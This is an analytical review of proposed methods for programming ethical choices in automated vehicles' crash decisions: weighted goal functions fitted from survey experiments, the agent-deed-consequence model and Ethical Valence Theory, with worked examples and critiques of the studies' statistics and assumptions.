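Adding scores can give a different result from a majority vote. Suppose two people use the weights above, and a third gives 0.9 to expected deaths and 0.1 to deaths among rule-abiding people. The first two prefer the lane (−0.5 against −0.6) and the third prefers the barrier (−0.6 against −0.9). The totals are −1.9 for the lane and −1.8 for the barrier, so the vehicle hits the barrier although most preferred the lane. Some will see this as a merit, because the third person's preference is stronger. But the method lets people choose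 the shape of their scoring functions, and without a common scale, someone with a steeper function would have more influence.

*Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles* (Gros, 2024) explains how such a function would fit into a vehicle's software. Neural networks would recognise objects and predict movements, while a separate part with explicit rules would contain the goal function. Developers would be responsible for the vehicle's technical performance and regulators for checking its ethical goals. If a weight proved objectionable, regulators could find and change it, which is much harder when a single network has learned its priorities from driving data.

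### Which attributes people consider relevant

Setting weights requires a list of attributes. Gros and colleagues took the list for their 2025 rating study largely from biomedical ethics, where doctors also have to allocate harm and benefit among people. They recruited 100 people on campus, all aged 18 to 34, to act as experiencers. In real use, a legislature or similar body would appoint them.

Participants read pairs of scenarios, each with a critical scenario that had a high probability of harm and a non-critical one. In one critical scenario, an empty vehicle with defective brakes approaches two pedestrians, a cashier and a lawyer. For each scenario, participants rated the relevance of every attribute from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). An attribute's overall score is its highest average rating among the scenarios designed to test it.

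| Attribute | Critical scenarios | Non-critical scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Perceived vulnerability | 3.55 | 3.27 |
| Moral responsibility for the danger | 3.11 | 2.89 |
| Fair innings (how much of a full life the victim has had) | 3.08 | 2.59 |
| Legality of the vehicle's action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Choosing by lottery | 2.39 | 2.03 |
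| Preserving the car | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Arrival time | 1.99 | 2.37 |
| Social utility | 1.86 | 1.63 |

Legality and preserving the car mattered more in low-stakes situations, while physical and psychological harm mattered more in high-stakes ones. Gros and colleagues conclude that a vehicle may need different weights for each. Social utility, which included profession and gender, came last in both. This agrees with the Moral Machine's sliders, where equality was the most common setting for both social status and gender. The result is also fairly robust, because several scenarios tested social utility and the ranking used only its highest average.

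These ratings cannot serve as weights. A score of 4.61 against 1.86 does not mean that physical harm should count two and a half times as much as social utility, because nobody had to trade one for the other. The ratings also don't show which way a factor should count. Someone who thinks lives should never depend on profession might rate it 1, but a 5 would not show whether the lawyer or the cashier should be safer.

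About half of the participants thought the list was incomplete. Based on their suggestions, Gros and colleagues added energy efficiency and environmental harm, which includes damage to property and animals.

The attributes on the list that concern the agent are arrival time, repair costs and energy efficiency. These are practical matters of running a car and have little to do with virtue ethics. The list omits whether the vehicle had been driving considerately before the emergency.

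### Estimating weights from choices

In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) asked 89 people recruited at a Dutch university to make trade-offs. They analysed 87 people's answers, after removing two participants who failed attention or consistency checks. Each participant answered 24 questions from a set of 30. Each question described two possible actions in a table of six attributes, and participants chose one action or neither.

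The six attributes were physical harm, psychological damage, moral responsibility, fair innings, legality and environmental harm. Gros and colleagues describe the first five as the most relevant in earlier experiments, but the list omits perceived vulnerability, which had ranked third in both kinds of scenario in the rating study.

The researchers did not mix the two lower levels of physical harm with the two higher ones in any question, because they expected participants always to avoid severe harm, which would have hidden the effect of every other factor. They therefore built a two-stage rule. If one action causes at most a minor injury and the other causes a severe injury or death, the vehicle chooses the action with less harm. If both actions fall into the same group, it compares weighted sums, with one set of weights for critical cases and another for non-critical ones.

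To estimate the weights, they used a multinomial logit model. It gives each option a score V, the sum of the weights for its attribute levels, and turns the scores into probabilities. For options A and B and the "neither" option N, the probability of choosing A is:

P(A) = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B) + e^V(N))

The software searches for the weights that make the participants' actual choices most probable. The table lists the published weights.

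| Attribute | Level | Critical | Non-critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | None | – | 1.09 |
| | Minor injury | – | −0.03 |
| | Severe injury | 0.45 | – |
| | Death | −0.70 | – |
| Psychological damage | None | – | 0.02 |
| | Low distress | – | −0.19 |
| | Moderate distress | −0.99 | −0.53 |
| | Severe trauma | −1.54 | −1.99 |
| Victim's responsibility | Full | 0.00 | −0.23 |
| | Partial | −1.40 | −0.34 |
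| | None | −1.89 | −0.72 |
| | Victim of external factors, such as a push | −1.47 | −0.91 |
| Victim's age | 80 or over | 0.00 | −0.48 |
| | 50 to 70 | −0.33 | −0.29 |
| | 20 to 49 | −1.77 | −0.63 |
| | Child | −1.30 | −0.80 |
| Vehicle's action | Legal | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| | Minor infraction | −1.71 | −0.58 |
| | Moderate infraction | −1.24 | −0.65 |
| | Severe violation | −1.87 | −0.99 |
| Environmental harm | Minimal | 0.00 | −0.34 |
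| | Low | 0.49 | −0.32 |
| | Moderate | −0.41 | −0.54 |
| | High | −0.60 | −1.00 |

### Applying the weights by hand

The running case must be simplified to fit these attributes. Assume that staying in the lane kills a pedestrian and hitting the barrier kills the passenger. Both victims are 35, and either death would cause severe trauma. The pedestrian is fully responsible and the passenger not at all. Both manoeuvres are legal, but hitting the barrier does moderate damage to the road.

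| Attribute | Stay in lane | Hit the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| Psychological damage | −1.54 | −1.54 |
| Victim's responsibility | 0.00 | −1.89 |
| Victim's age | −1.77 | −1.77 |
| Vehicle's action | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Environmental harm | 0.00 | −0.41 |
| Total | −4.01 | −6.31 |

The lane scores 2.30 points more than the barrier. Without the "neither" option, the probability that a participant would choose the lane is 1 / (1 + e^−2.30), or 91%. The published model also has constants for the first option (2.44), the second (2.15) and neither (−4.60). With these constants and the lane as the first option, the probabilities are 89% for the lane, 7% for the barrier and 4% for neither. The constants describe how people fill in a questionnaire, so a vehicle should not use them.

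The calculation had to leave out the number of pedestrians and each person's chance of dying because the fitted function has no attribute for either. It would therefore keep the vehicle in its lane whether there was one pedestrian or thirty. A weighted sum that included the number of pedestrians could in principle let the red light decide the outcome when two people were at risk but not when five were.

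Adding probabilities would require both another column in the table and a way to compare the severity of outcomes. In the running case, a pedestrian with a 0.5 chance of death also has a 0.5 chance of no harm. To average the two, a designer needs to know how much worse death is than no harm. Participants in the experiment were not asked to compare these outcomes, and the two sets of weights have no common scale.

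### How far to trust the weights

Severe injury's positive weight of 0.45 in critical cases does not mean that participants approved of it. Every critical question involved either a severe injury or a death, so the model could estimate only how much worse death is. That gap is 0.45 − (−0.70) = 1.15 points. Weights of 0 and −1.15 would give the same probabilities for the two actions, as would 10 and 8.85. For every attribute in the table, only the gaps between levels are meaningful.

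Some of the model's results are hard to believe. Suppose one action is fully legal but kills someone, while another runs a red light and severely injures the person instead. All else being equal, the legal action scores −0.70 and the illegal one scores 0.45 − 1.87 = −1.42, so the model predicts that 67% of participants would choose the fatal action. The two-stage rule does not prevent this, because severe injury and death belong to the same group. Yet all participants said that physical harm should always be taken into account, while only 13% said so about legality.

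The design of the experiment probably explains such results. Only 12 of the 30 questions were critical, so the choices between two actions provide 12 percentages, one for each question. These cannot determine the 14 gaps between levels that the critical model needs to describe its six attributes, so the remaining information has to come from the 3.4% of answers that chose neither action. Separating the attributes properly would require more questions, because more participants would only make the existing percentages more precise.

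Correlations between the estimated weights are a symptom of this problem. If two attributes usually change together from question to question, the model cannot separate their effects on people's answers, and an error in one weight goes along with an error in the other. Correlations were stronger than 0.8 for 30 pairs of weights in the non-critical model and 13 pairs in the critical model. Gros and colleagues interpret many of the correlations as moral associations in participants' minds. They are more cautious about the correlation of 0.76 between being a victim of external factors and moderate environmental damage, which they say may come from the design. The design seems likely to explain the other correlations too.

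Before testing how well the models predict choices, the researchers dropped or merged some of the weights, leaving about 14 in each. They fitted these simpler models to four fifths of the answers, predicted the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every fifth once. On average, the models correctly predicted 63.8% of choices between the two actions (ranging from 57.5% to 66.6%), compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

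This accuracy is for new answers to familiar questions, because there were only 30 questions and practically all of them appeared in both the fitting data and the test data. It therefore gives little indication of how well the function would predict people's choices in a crash dilemma the researchers had not included.

Gros and colleagues also report a good statistical fit, with values of 0.43 and 0.46 on a scale where 0 means no better than treating all three options as equally likely. But a model that gave "neither" a probability of 3.4%, its share of the answers, and split the rest evenly between the two actions would already score about 0.26. More than half of the reported fit therefore doesn't depend on moral attributes.

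Accuracy can be low even if the attributes are right, because people disagree. If they split 65 to 35 on every question, no function that gives everyone the same answer can predict more than 65% of their choices. Participants disagreed a lot. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.29, and researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Gros and colleagues attribute the disagreement to real differences in values, and suggest estimating separate functions for groups who think alike. Someone would then have to decide which group's function the vehicles use.

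A more varied sample could show further disagreement. Of the participants, 78% were students, 80% were aged 18 to 24, and only 8% mainly travelled by car. People under 35 made almost all of the judgments about people over 80.

The choice experiment also did not confirm the rating study's finding that participants considered legality more relevant when the stakes were low. The gap between a legal action and a severe violation was 1.87 points in critical cases and 1.01 in non-critical ones. Points are not directly comparable between the two models, but legality's share of the summed gaps is. That share is about a quarter in both models (1.87 of 7.77 and 1.01 of 4.00), excluding psychological damage, which had fewer levels in critical questions.

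### Is the two-stage rule still a weighted sum?

The first stage of the rule gives lexical priority to reducing physical harm, so other attributes count only when both actions fall into the same harm group. In a weighted sum, by contrast, enough of one attribute can usually outweigh another.

For the attributes in the experiment, a weighted sum can reproduce the rule. The worst possible non-critical action scores −5.72 and the best possible critical action scores −0.05. If every non-critical action gets a bonus of more than 5.67 points, it will outscore every critical one. A designer could therefore add a bonus of 6 and compare all actions in a single step.

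The bonus no longer imitates lexical priority if the function adds up harm across people. A minor injury lowers the score by 1.12 points compared with no harm, so six minor injuries would lower it by 6.72 points and outweigh the bonus. The vehicle would then severely injure one person to spare six people small fractures. Under lexical priority, no number of minor injuries could have that effect, whereas a larger bonus would only raise the number of minor injuries needed. The two-stage rule is therefore a priority rule with a weighted sum inside each group, and choosing between strict priority and a large bonus is itself a moral decision.

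The boundary between the groups is also oddly placed. The rule treats the step from a minor to a severe injury as more important than everything else combined, but gives the step from a severe injury to death only 1.15 points. Participants' choices cannot justify this difference, because the researchers decided which levels to put in the same question.

On the road, a vehicle would have to decide which group each manoeuvre belongs to. Gros and colleagues suggest using thresholds for the probability and severity of harm, and warn that misclassification could lead to inconsistent decisions. For example, if a 1% chance of severe injury made a manoeuvre critical, the vehicle would always choose a manoeuvre with a 0.9% chance over one with a 1.1% chance, however illegal or destructive the first was.

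Adding weights independently also means that a victim's responsibility has the same weight at every age, although several participants said it mattered less to them when the victim was a child. For a child who ran into the road, responsibility and age add up to −1.30, and for an innocent 80-year-old on a crossing they add up to −1.89. If all else is equal, the vehicle hits the child. To avoid this, designers would need to add a separate weight for the combination of childhood and responsibility, and ask more questions to estimate it.

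### Correcting the function through feedback

Aliman and Kester expect people's judgments to change, so they want society to update the function at regular intervals, much as a democracy holds elections. Before a vehicle uses a new function, researchers could let people experience its decisions in films or virtual reality and measure how pleasant or unpleasant people find them. After launch, society would check the function against a measure agreed beforehand, such as satisfaction with the vehicles or general well-being.

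Gros and colleagues divide this process, the Socio-Technological Feedback Loop, into four connected loops. In the governance loop, regulators set legal and moral limits. In the design loop, researchers turn public preferences into rules for the vehicle, which engineers build and test in the development loop. The operation loop covers the vehicle's use on the road and returns information to the other three.

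The researchers next plan to show people simulated decisions together with the reasons for them, such as which attributes had priority. This test matters most for social acceptance because the choice experiment measured only preferences. It could also reveal errors like the preference for a death over a red-light violation, if the simulations include such cases.

Someone must have the authority to act on feedback. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, propose that government bodies define the functions with input from citizens and other stakeholders. The functions could differ between regions, and manufacturers could still adapt their vehicles' driving to their brand. However, manufacturers would have to be barred from giving passengers extra protection, or they would compete to offer it and the social dilemma would return.

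### Can a non-normative framework justify a decision?

Aliman and Kester call augmented utilitarianism non-normative, but later descriptions vary. The rating study calls it descriptive. The choice experiment lists it among normative frameworks in its introduction but calls it non-normative in its methods section. In her 2026 thesis, Gros calls it meta-ethical. The label matters because the family of someone killed by a vehicle will want to know why the decision was right, and a description of other people's preferences does not explain that.

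According to Aliman and Kester, the framework identifies what a society should want an agent to do "if this society wants to maximize expected utility". This advice is conditional and gives no reason to adopt that goal. The advice also depends on moral choices about how to construct the score, such as giving everyone the same total weight and adding scores instead of counting votes. These choices may be reasonable, but they need a defence that neuroscience and psychology cannot supply. Aliman and Kester also hope that the process will lead to "ethical enhancement", which presupposes a standard by which some judgments are better than others.

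The framework can still support a more limited justification. A manufacturer could show which attributes decided the outcome, what weights they had and who approved them. In the rating study, Gros and colleagues leave the normative part to the experiencers and the body that appoints them, and say that legislators should decide whether to include a disputed attribute. The justification then rests on the appointing body's legitimacy. This avoids deriving what a vehicle ought to do directly from what people prefer, but the framework then provides no grounds of its own for rejecting a popular prejudice. Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice would reject a preference that no reasonable theory supports, whereas this framework relies on regulators to notice it.

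Many participants in the choice experiment were uncomfortable with using age, and 12% said that vehicles should never consider it. Participants' choices nevertheless gave age one of the largest effects in critical cases, with a gap of 1.77 points between an 80-year-old and an adult under 50. The fitted weights reflect the choices but not the discomfort. A regulator who thinks the discomfort is the better guide can set the weight for age to zero, but would need another theory to justify doing so.

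## Judging the agent, the deed and the consequence

The experiments on augmented utilitarianism left out the agent's character, which is central to the agent-deed-consequence model. Veljko Dubljević and Eric Racine proposed this model in 2014 to explain how people make quick moral judgments. They argue that people simultaneously evaluate the character and intentions of the person who acts (the agent), what that person does (the deed), and what results from it (the consequence). Each evaluation is positive or negative, and together they determine how acceptable the situation seems.

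Judgments of the agent, the deed and the consequence correspond to virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism, respectively. Dubljević and Racine think each theory seems plausible because it captures one of the evaluations people make anyway, but that it leads to outlandish conclusions when applied alone.

People readily approve when the agent, the deed and the consequence are all good. In an example from *Cooperative behavior in the workplace* (2023), a courageous woman jumps into a pond to save a drowning baby, and everyone survives. Mixed cases are harder to judge. Dubljević, Sattler and Racine (2018), in *Deciphering moral intuition*, write them as formulas such as [A+] [D−] [C+] = [MJ+], where MJ stands for moral judgment. This formula means that people accept a wrong deed if the agent is good and things turn out well, as in their example of lying to a serial killer who asks where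 his intended victims are.

### Eight versions of a school run

Later experiments applied the model to everyday driving. In *Moral judgment in realistic traffic scenarios*, Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević (2023) argue that crashes usually result from ordinary bad decisions, such as changing lanes without signalling. They also object that trolley problems set rules against consequences and leave out character.

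In the scenario the group has used most, a parent is late driving a child to school when a traffic light turns yellow. The parent is either caring or abusive, and either stops or accelerates to beat the red light. The child either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor collision. These three components, with two values each, give eight versions.

Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025), in *Morality on the road*, tested these versions on people with at least a master's degree in philosophy, most of them in North America. Of the 306 who finished the survey, the researchers excluded 32 who had chosen the same number throughout a set of questions, which left 274. Each participant read one randomly chosen version of the school run and one of a story about a man driving his mother's cat to an animal hospital. They rated what the driver did from 1 (not at all acceptable) to 10 (completely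 acceptable), once for themselves and once for society. The two ratings were so similar that the researchers averaged them.

Across both stories, all three components had a statistically significant effect. The deed accounted for 9.8% of the variation in ratings, character for 5.1% and the consequence for 3.8%. The cat story alone showed no significant pattern, so the researchers repeated the analysis with only the school run. Judging from their averages, a caring parent scored about 2.4 points more than an abusive one, stopping added 2.5 points, and a good outcome added 1.4. Character had a larger published effect size than the deed (15% against 12%), but the deed was slightly ahead in the averages and test statistics, so the two are best regarded as equally important here.

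The effects were not additive, because stopping and a good outcome each raised a caring parent's rating more than an abusive parent's. Stopping raised a caring parent's rating by 3.18 points, from 4.59 to 7.77, but an abusive parent's by only 1.80, from 2.87 to 4.67. A good outcome added 2.08 points for a caring parent and 0.76 for an abusive one.

These averages are enough to estimate a rating for each version. A caring parent who accelerated scored 4.59 on average. Adding half of the 2.08-point difference between outcomes gives 5.6 for a good outcome, and subtracting half gives 3.6 for a collision. This assumes that the outcome matters equally whether or not the parent stopped, and the researchers found no significant interaction between outcome and stopping.

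| Parent | At the yellow light | Outcome | Estimated rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | Stops | On time | 8.8 |
| Caring | Stops | Collision | 6.7 |
| Caring | Accelerates | On time | 5.6 |
| Caring | Accelerates | Collision | 3.6 |
| Abusive | Stops | On time | 5.0 |
| Abusive | Stops | Collision | 4.3 |
| Abusive | Accelerates | On time | 3.3 |
| Abusive | Accelerates | Collision | 2.5 |

The formula predicts a positive judgment when a good agent does a bad deed that has a good outcome. The estimated rating for that version is 5.6, barely above the scale's midpoint of 5.5, so calling the judgment positive overstates how much people approved.

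The caring parent who accelerates also loses two points if there is a collision, although the decision is the same with or without one. Philosophers call this moral luck. Pflanzer and colleagues consider it a limitation of their study, because a vehicle has to choose before anyone knows the outcome. They recommend that people judge decisions by their expected consequences.

### Did the philosophers' theories matter?

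The researchers asked participants how much they agreed with 11 statements about what matters morally, and sorted them into three groups by their answers. The weights of the agent, the deed and the consequence did not differ significantly between the groups, although one would expect deontologists to care most about the traffic light and utilitarians about the collision. In *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions?*, a press release from his university, NC State, Dubljević says that "they all reached the same conclusions" and that the findings can therefore be generalised.

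The study is too weak to support that. The largest group, labelled virtue ethicists, made up 58% of the sample, but its members agreed strongly with all three theories. They scored higher on deontology than the group labelled deontologists (5.47 against 5.15 out of 7), and higher on utilitarianism than the utilitarians (5.93 against 5.53). The sorting therefore partly separated people who agreed with all three theories from people who were more selective. There were also only 37 deontologists, and each rated just one version of the school run. In the 2018 experiments, which were not about traffic, participants' preferred theories did partly change the effects of character and consequences.

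### Videos and immersive simulations

Mostly the same researchers ran the two studies in *Goodness behind a wheel*. For the first, they invited nearly 4,000 people who had submitted work to a bioethics journal and kept 457 of the responses. Of these ethicists, 231 read slightly adapted versions of the school run and the cat story, including the one that had shown no pattern the year before, and 226 watched them as animated clips.

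In the second study, 146 students each watched 15 clips from five stories on a 360-degree screen. In one of the new stories, a driver has to make way for an ambulance on a narrow mountain road. In another, a cow crosses in front of a man who is taking his pregnant wife to hospital. The researchers left out the versions in which the three components were all good or all bad, so every clip contained a conflict.

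The table shows how many points each component added to the average rating. The students' figures are for personal acceptability, and their ratings for society were similar.

| Participants | Good character | Obeying the rule | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, text (2025, school run only) | 2.4 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Ethicists, text (2026) | 1.1 | −1.4 | 2.0 |
| Ethicists, video (2026) | 3.7 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
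| Students, immersive video (2026) | 3.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

In both the 2025 and 2026 results, good drivers got better ratings than bad ones. A good outcome also raised ratings in every group except the ethicists who watched videos, for whom the difference was not significant. People's preferred theory did not significantly change the effects of the components in either paper. The 2026 evidence on this point is better because the ethicists divided almost evenly among the three theories.

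The results on traffic rules conflict. In 2025, obeying the light affected ratings as much as character did. A year later, ethicists who read nearly the same text rated drivers who broke the rule 1.4 points higher. The researchers had not expected this and have no compelling explanation. They suggest that participants may have seen the violations as minor or justified by the circumstances. That could explain why breaking a rule made little difference, but it is less clear why it would improve a rating. Until someone repeats the experiment, the text results are a poor basis for deciding how much weight a vehicle should give to traffic law.

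In the immersive study, students who leaned towards deontology rated rule-breakers slightly higher than drivers who obeyed the rules. This odd result may come from the study's design, which left out the all-good and all-bad versions. As a result, two thirds of the clips with a law-abiding driver showed a bad character and two thirds had a bad outcome, while both proportions were one third for rule-breakers. In the whole sample, simply comparing the two sets of clips would therefore turn a 0.88-point advantage for obeying the rule into a disadvantage of about 0.45 (0.88 − 3.27/3 − 0.73/3).

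The size of the character effect also depends on the scenes the researchers chose. The clips opened with striking cruelty to a child or a stray dog, whereas the violations and collisions were minor. The researchers acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the importance of character. The ranking might have been reversed if they had compared a slightly impatient parent with a patient one, and a driver who sped through a red light with one who stopped. The results show that character can affect judgments of driving, but they don't provide general weights for character, law and outcomes.

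### From ratings to vehicle behaviour

Pflanzer and colleagues propose giving each component a value between 0 and 1 and a weight that reflects its importance. A vehicle could then score each manoeuvre as

score = w_A × A + w_D × D + w_C × C

which has the same form as an ethical goal function with three attributes. Cecchini and Dubljević, in *Moral Complexity in Traffic*, specify what the values would measure: driving style for the agent, compliance with traffic rules for the deed, and the distribution of risk for the consequence. Each would have its own settings. NC State (2025) also describes a version of the model by Daniel Shussett and Dubljević in deontic logic, a formal language for what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. That is closer to software than a set of survey results is, but a programmer would still need to know which deeds to forbid.

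In the running example, suppose the vehicle has been driving carefully, so A is 1 for every manoeuvre. Let D be 1 for a legal manoeuvre and 0 for mounting the pavement, and let C be 1 minus the expected number of deaths.

| Manoeuvre | A | D | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mount the pavement | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Hit the barrier | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

The barrier manoeuvre scores at least as well as the others on every component and has the best consequence, so it ranks first whatever positive weights the designers choose. The red light does not affect the result because D describes the vehicle's deed, not the pedestrians'. To include it, the designers would have to evaluate the pedestrians as agents too. Cecchini and colleagues mention that their list of drivers' virtues and vices could be adapted for pedestrians. But the experiments varied only the driver's character, so they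 provide no evidence that people want a vehicle to protect careless pedestrians less.

This calculation is only an illustration. The group has not yet produced a working decision rule for a vehicle. In 2023, NC State's *To Help Autonomous Vehicles Make Moral Decisions, Researchers Ditch the ‘Trolley Problem’* announced a plan to collect ratings from thousands of people, run more interactive experiments, write algorithms, and test how these perform. *Goodness behind a wheel*, published in September 2026, still describes turning the model into algorithms as future research. It also proposes first repeating the experiments with participants as drivers or passengers. In a 2020 NC State release, Dubljević called for rigorous tests in driving simulators before any supposedly ethical vehicle regularly shares the road with people.

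Gros and colleagues criticise the model for not specifying which attributes belong to each component. The consequence component, for example, could include injuries, distress, delay and property damage, and the model provides no way to compare them.

### What could stand in for character

A vehicle is neither caring nor abusive, so designers need something else to evaluate as the agent, such as the user's purpose. Pflanzer and colleagues contrast a car rushing an injured person to hospital with one escaping from the police after a robbery. Most people would judge the same speeding differently in the two cases. But a passenger can lie about their purpose, checking it would invade their privacy, and a vehicle on its way to collect someone has no passenger. Purpose also overlaps with consequences. The reason to hurry to hospital is that the patient may otherwise die, and a designer who includes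 this under both agent and consequence counts it twice.

The maker's intention is easier to establish, for instance from design documents. It matters when assigning blame after a crash, because a company that knowingly saved money on brakes deserves more blame than one that made an honest mistake. But it is little help in choosing a manoeuvre. All of a vehicle's possible manoeuvres have the same maker, so including the maker's intention adds the same amount to every score and leaves the ranking unchanged.

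For vehicles, the researchers favour the option of driving style. *Goodness behind a wheel* suggests that gentle acceleration and braking, or courtesy at intersections, could be signs of good character. Cecchini and colleagues cite a simulator study in which people's trust in a self-driving car varied with whether it drove aggressively or prudently. One advantage of using style is that other road users can see it and designers can control it. However, tailgating is objectionable largely because it is dangerous and often illegal, so style overlaps with the other two components.

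This proposal also does not match the evidence. Cecchini and colleagues argue that people on the road should be judged only as road users, not by their morality outside traffic. But the character effect in the school run comes from whether the parent is caring or abusive. Nobody has yet shown that smooth braking earns a vehicle the same goodwill that being caring earns a parent. If it did, manufacturers could exploit this. The caring parent who accelerated scored about as high as the abusive parent who stopped (4.59 against 4.67), which suggests that a pleasant manner might make people more tolerant of a vehicle's violations. That would make the vehicle more socially acceptable without making the violations more ethically acceptable.

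The agent component may be more useful when a vehicle has to judge other drivers. Suppose five attackers are driving a truck into a crowd, and an automated vehicle must hit either the truck or a pedestrian. A rule that only minimises deaths could spare the attackers and hit the pedestrian. A vehicle that recognised the attackers' intent could avoid this. Cecchini and colleagues list four possible sources of information about intent: signals that identify a vehicle as an ambulance or as stolen, a driver's accident record, ethical settings that vehicles share with each other, and driving style. All of these can mislead. As they point out, someone weaving through traffic and sounding the horn may be taking a patient to the emergency department. A record of past accidents is even weaker evidence of what a driver intends now, and using it to decide whom to endanger would punish people for old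 mistakes.

### When the components conflict

Cecchini and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how the agent, deed and consequence components interact when they support different judgments, and they have no specific hypotheses about the weights. This is an ordinary gap in a theory of how people judge, and more experiments could fill it, but a vehicle at a yellow light has to stop or go before those experiments are done.

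Suppose stopping will make the child miss school and accelerating will get the child there on time. If a designer uses the effects in the earlier table as weights, the 2025 philosophers' figures favour stopping, because obeying the rule is worth 2.5 points and a good outcome 1.4. The figures from the ethicists who watched videos also favour stopping (1.7 against 0.1), as do the students', but only narrowly (0.9 against 0.7). The figures from the ethicists who read the text favour accelerating on both counts. The bad outcome in the school run included a collision, so a late arrival alone should count for less, but this would not change any of the four results. The vehicle's behaviour would therefore depend on which group the designer consulted and whether that group read the story or watched it.

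Better data might settle the weights for yellow lights, but those weights would not necessarily apply to crash dilemmas. In the 2018 experiments, the strength of the components varied when the stakes were high. The high-stakes story was about a hijacked aeroplane, and no traffic experiment with the model has yet involved a death.

Even if the weights were stable, it would still be unclear whether the vehicle should follow them. It is reasonable to give a judgment that combines three respected theories the benefit of the doubt when all three agree, but when they conflict, none of them supports the weighted average. A strict deontologist thinks that no outcome, however good, can make a forbidden act permissible, and a utilitarian thinks that the driver's character has no bearing on whether the act was right. Virtue ethics does not fit the model well either. The model treats the driver's character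 as fixed before the light changes, and as making whatever the driver does next seem better or worse. A virtue ethicist would instead ask what a caring parent would do at the light, and would probably conclude that such a parent would stop.

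## Weighing road users' claims and choosing impartially

The agent-deed-consequence model has no rule for a crash in which its components conflict. Ethical Valence Theory and the Rawlsian algorithm do, because they compare the people at risk instead of three aspects of one act. Ethical Valence Theory uses public preferences to decide whose safety comes first. The Rawlsian algorithm disregards those preferences and applies a rule that people might agree to if they did not know who they would be.

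### Claims, valences and moral profiles

In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) assume that everyone near a vehicle, including its passengers, has a claim not to be harmed by it. This claim is stronger when the likely injury is worse. They also give each person a valence, a rank that reflects how acceptable society finds it to protect that kind of person. A moral profile then settles conflicts between passengers and everyone else.

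Evans and colleagues call their work a "what if" study and do not prescribe any ranking or profile. Their sample ranking puts young pedestrians first, followed by old pedestrians, young vehicle occupants, old occupants, adult pedestrians and adult occupants. Between two groups, the one with more high-ranking members takes precedence. One of their two sample profiles, risk-averse altruism, protects the highest-ranked road user as long as the passengers' own risk is not severe. The other, threshold egoism, protects the passengers as long as the risk to anyone who ranks above them is not severe.

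The vehicle makes its decision in four steps:

1. It checks every manoeuvre against three duties: not to endanger its passengers, not to endanger other road users, and to obey traffic rules. If every manoeuvre breaks at least one duty, the ethical procedure takes over from the ordinary planner.
2. It estimates the harm to each person as their sudden change in speed multiplied by a vulnerability constant. The constant is 1 / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of severe injury at that speed, so a 50% probability doubles the harm. Because a vehicle may miss its intended path, it averages the harm over the places where it could end up.
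3. It checks whether the change in speed exceeds a threshold for severe injury. The threshold is 6.94 metres per second (25 km/h) for a pedestrian and 7.78 (28 km/h) for a frontal collision between vehicles or with a wall.
4. Under risk-averse altruism, it rules out manoeuvres that are too dangerous for its passengers and picks the one with the least expected harm to the highest-ranked road user. If no manoeuvre is left, it minimises harm to its passengers. Under threshold egoism, it minimises harm to its passengers until the risk to a higher-ranked person becomes severe, and then minimises harm to that person.

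Evans and colleagues apply this to a vehicle with one young and two adult passengers that must hit a young pedestrian, another car or a wall. At 27 km/h, the altruistic vehicle hits the wall and the egoistic one hits the pedestrian. At 54 km/h, hitting the wall would severely injure the passengers, so the altruistic vehicle hits the pedestrian instead. The egoistic vehicle hits the wall, because hitting the pedestrian would severely injure someone who ranks above its passengers. Someone who bought an "egoistic" vehicle for their own safety would therefore lose its protection in fast crashes, when they need it most.

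### Applying the theory to the running case

The running case gives chances of death instead of speeds, so here the chance of death stands for harm, and a chance of 0.1 or more counts as severe. Everyone involved is an adult. The sample ranking places pedestrians above the passenger, and the two people on the crossing above the single bystander.

An altruistic vehicle rules out the barrier, which has a 0.6 chance of killing its passenger. Of the other two manoeuvres, it picks the one that spares the pair on the crossing, so it mounts the pavement and drives at the bystander. An egoistic vehicle would prefer the lane or the pavement, but both put higher-ranked people at severe risk, so it hits the barrier. (This follows the definitions of the profiles. In their own example, Evans and colleagues also treat a fast collision with a pedestrian as severe for the vehicle, even though they calculate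 no harm to its occupants.)

Crossing on red can affect the decision by lowering a person's rank. Suppose the public ranks people who cross on red below the passenger, and the bystander above both. The altruistic vehicle then stays in its lane to protect the bystander. The egoistic vehicle does too, because only the bystander ranks above the passenger, and staying in the lane does not endanger the bystander. Both vehicles would stay in the lane even if thirty people were crossing on red, since greater numbers cannot make up for a lower rank. In this case the ranking matters more than the choice between altruism and egoism.

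### Who sets the valences?

Evans and colleagues leave this open. They mention surveys, information from passengers, and data that vehicles exchange, and they expect more detailed rankings to match public opinion better. But more detailed rankings also leave more room for prejudice. If designers turned Moral Machine users' slight preference for sparing women into a ranking, the vehicle would put women first every time. A weighted sum would at least give that preference only a small weight.

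The sample ranking also only partly reflects public opinion. Evans and colleagues base it on evidence that Western societies prefer to spare the young and the vulnerable, and they place people over 65 above younger adults. But participants in the 2019 experiments by Sütfeld and colleagues rarely spared elderly people, and most people Bigman and Gray surveyed wanted vehicles to ignore age.

Age is a further problem because it can affect both the claim and the valence. Old people are more likely to die in a collision, which strengthens their claim, but their valence would be low in a society that favours the young. A designer who includes both has to make sure that survey respondents were not already thinking of frailty when they answered.

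The German ethics commission's ban on distinctions by personal features would leave little more than categories such as cyclist and pedestrian. Those categories are better justified than gender. One expert interviewed for *All things equal*, a 2025 study of opinions about crash dilemmas, argued that people who travel in automated vehicles take on responsibility for the risk, whereas pedestrians do not. That is a reason to rank pedestrians higher that does not depend on their personal features.

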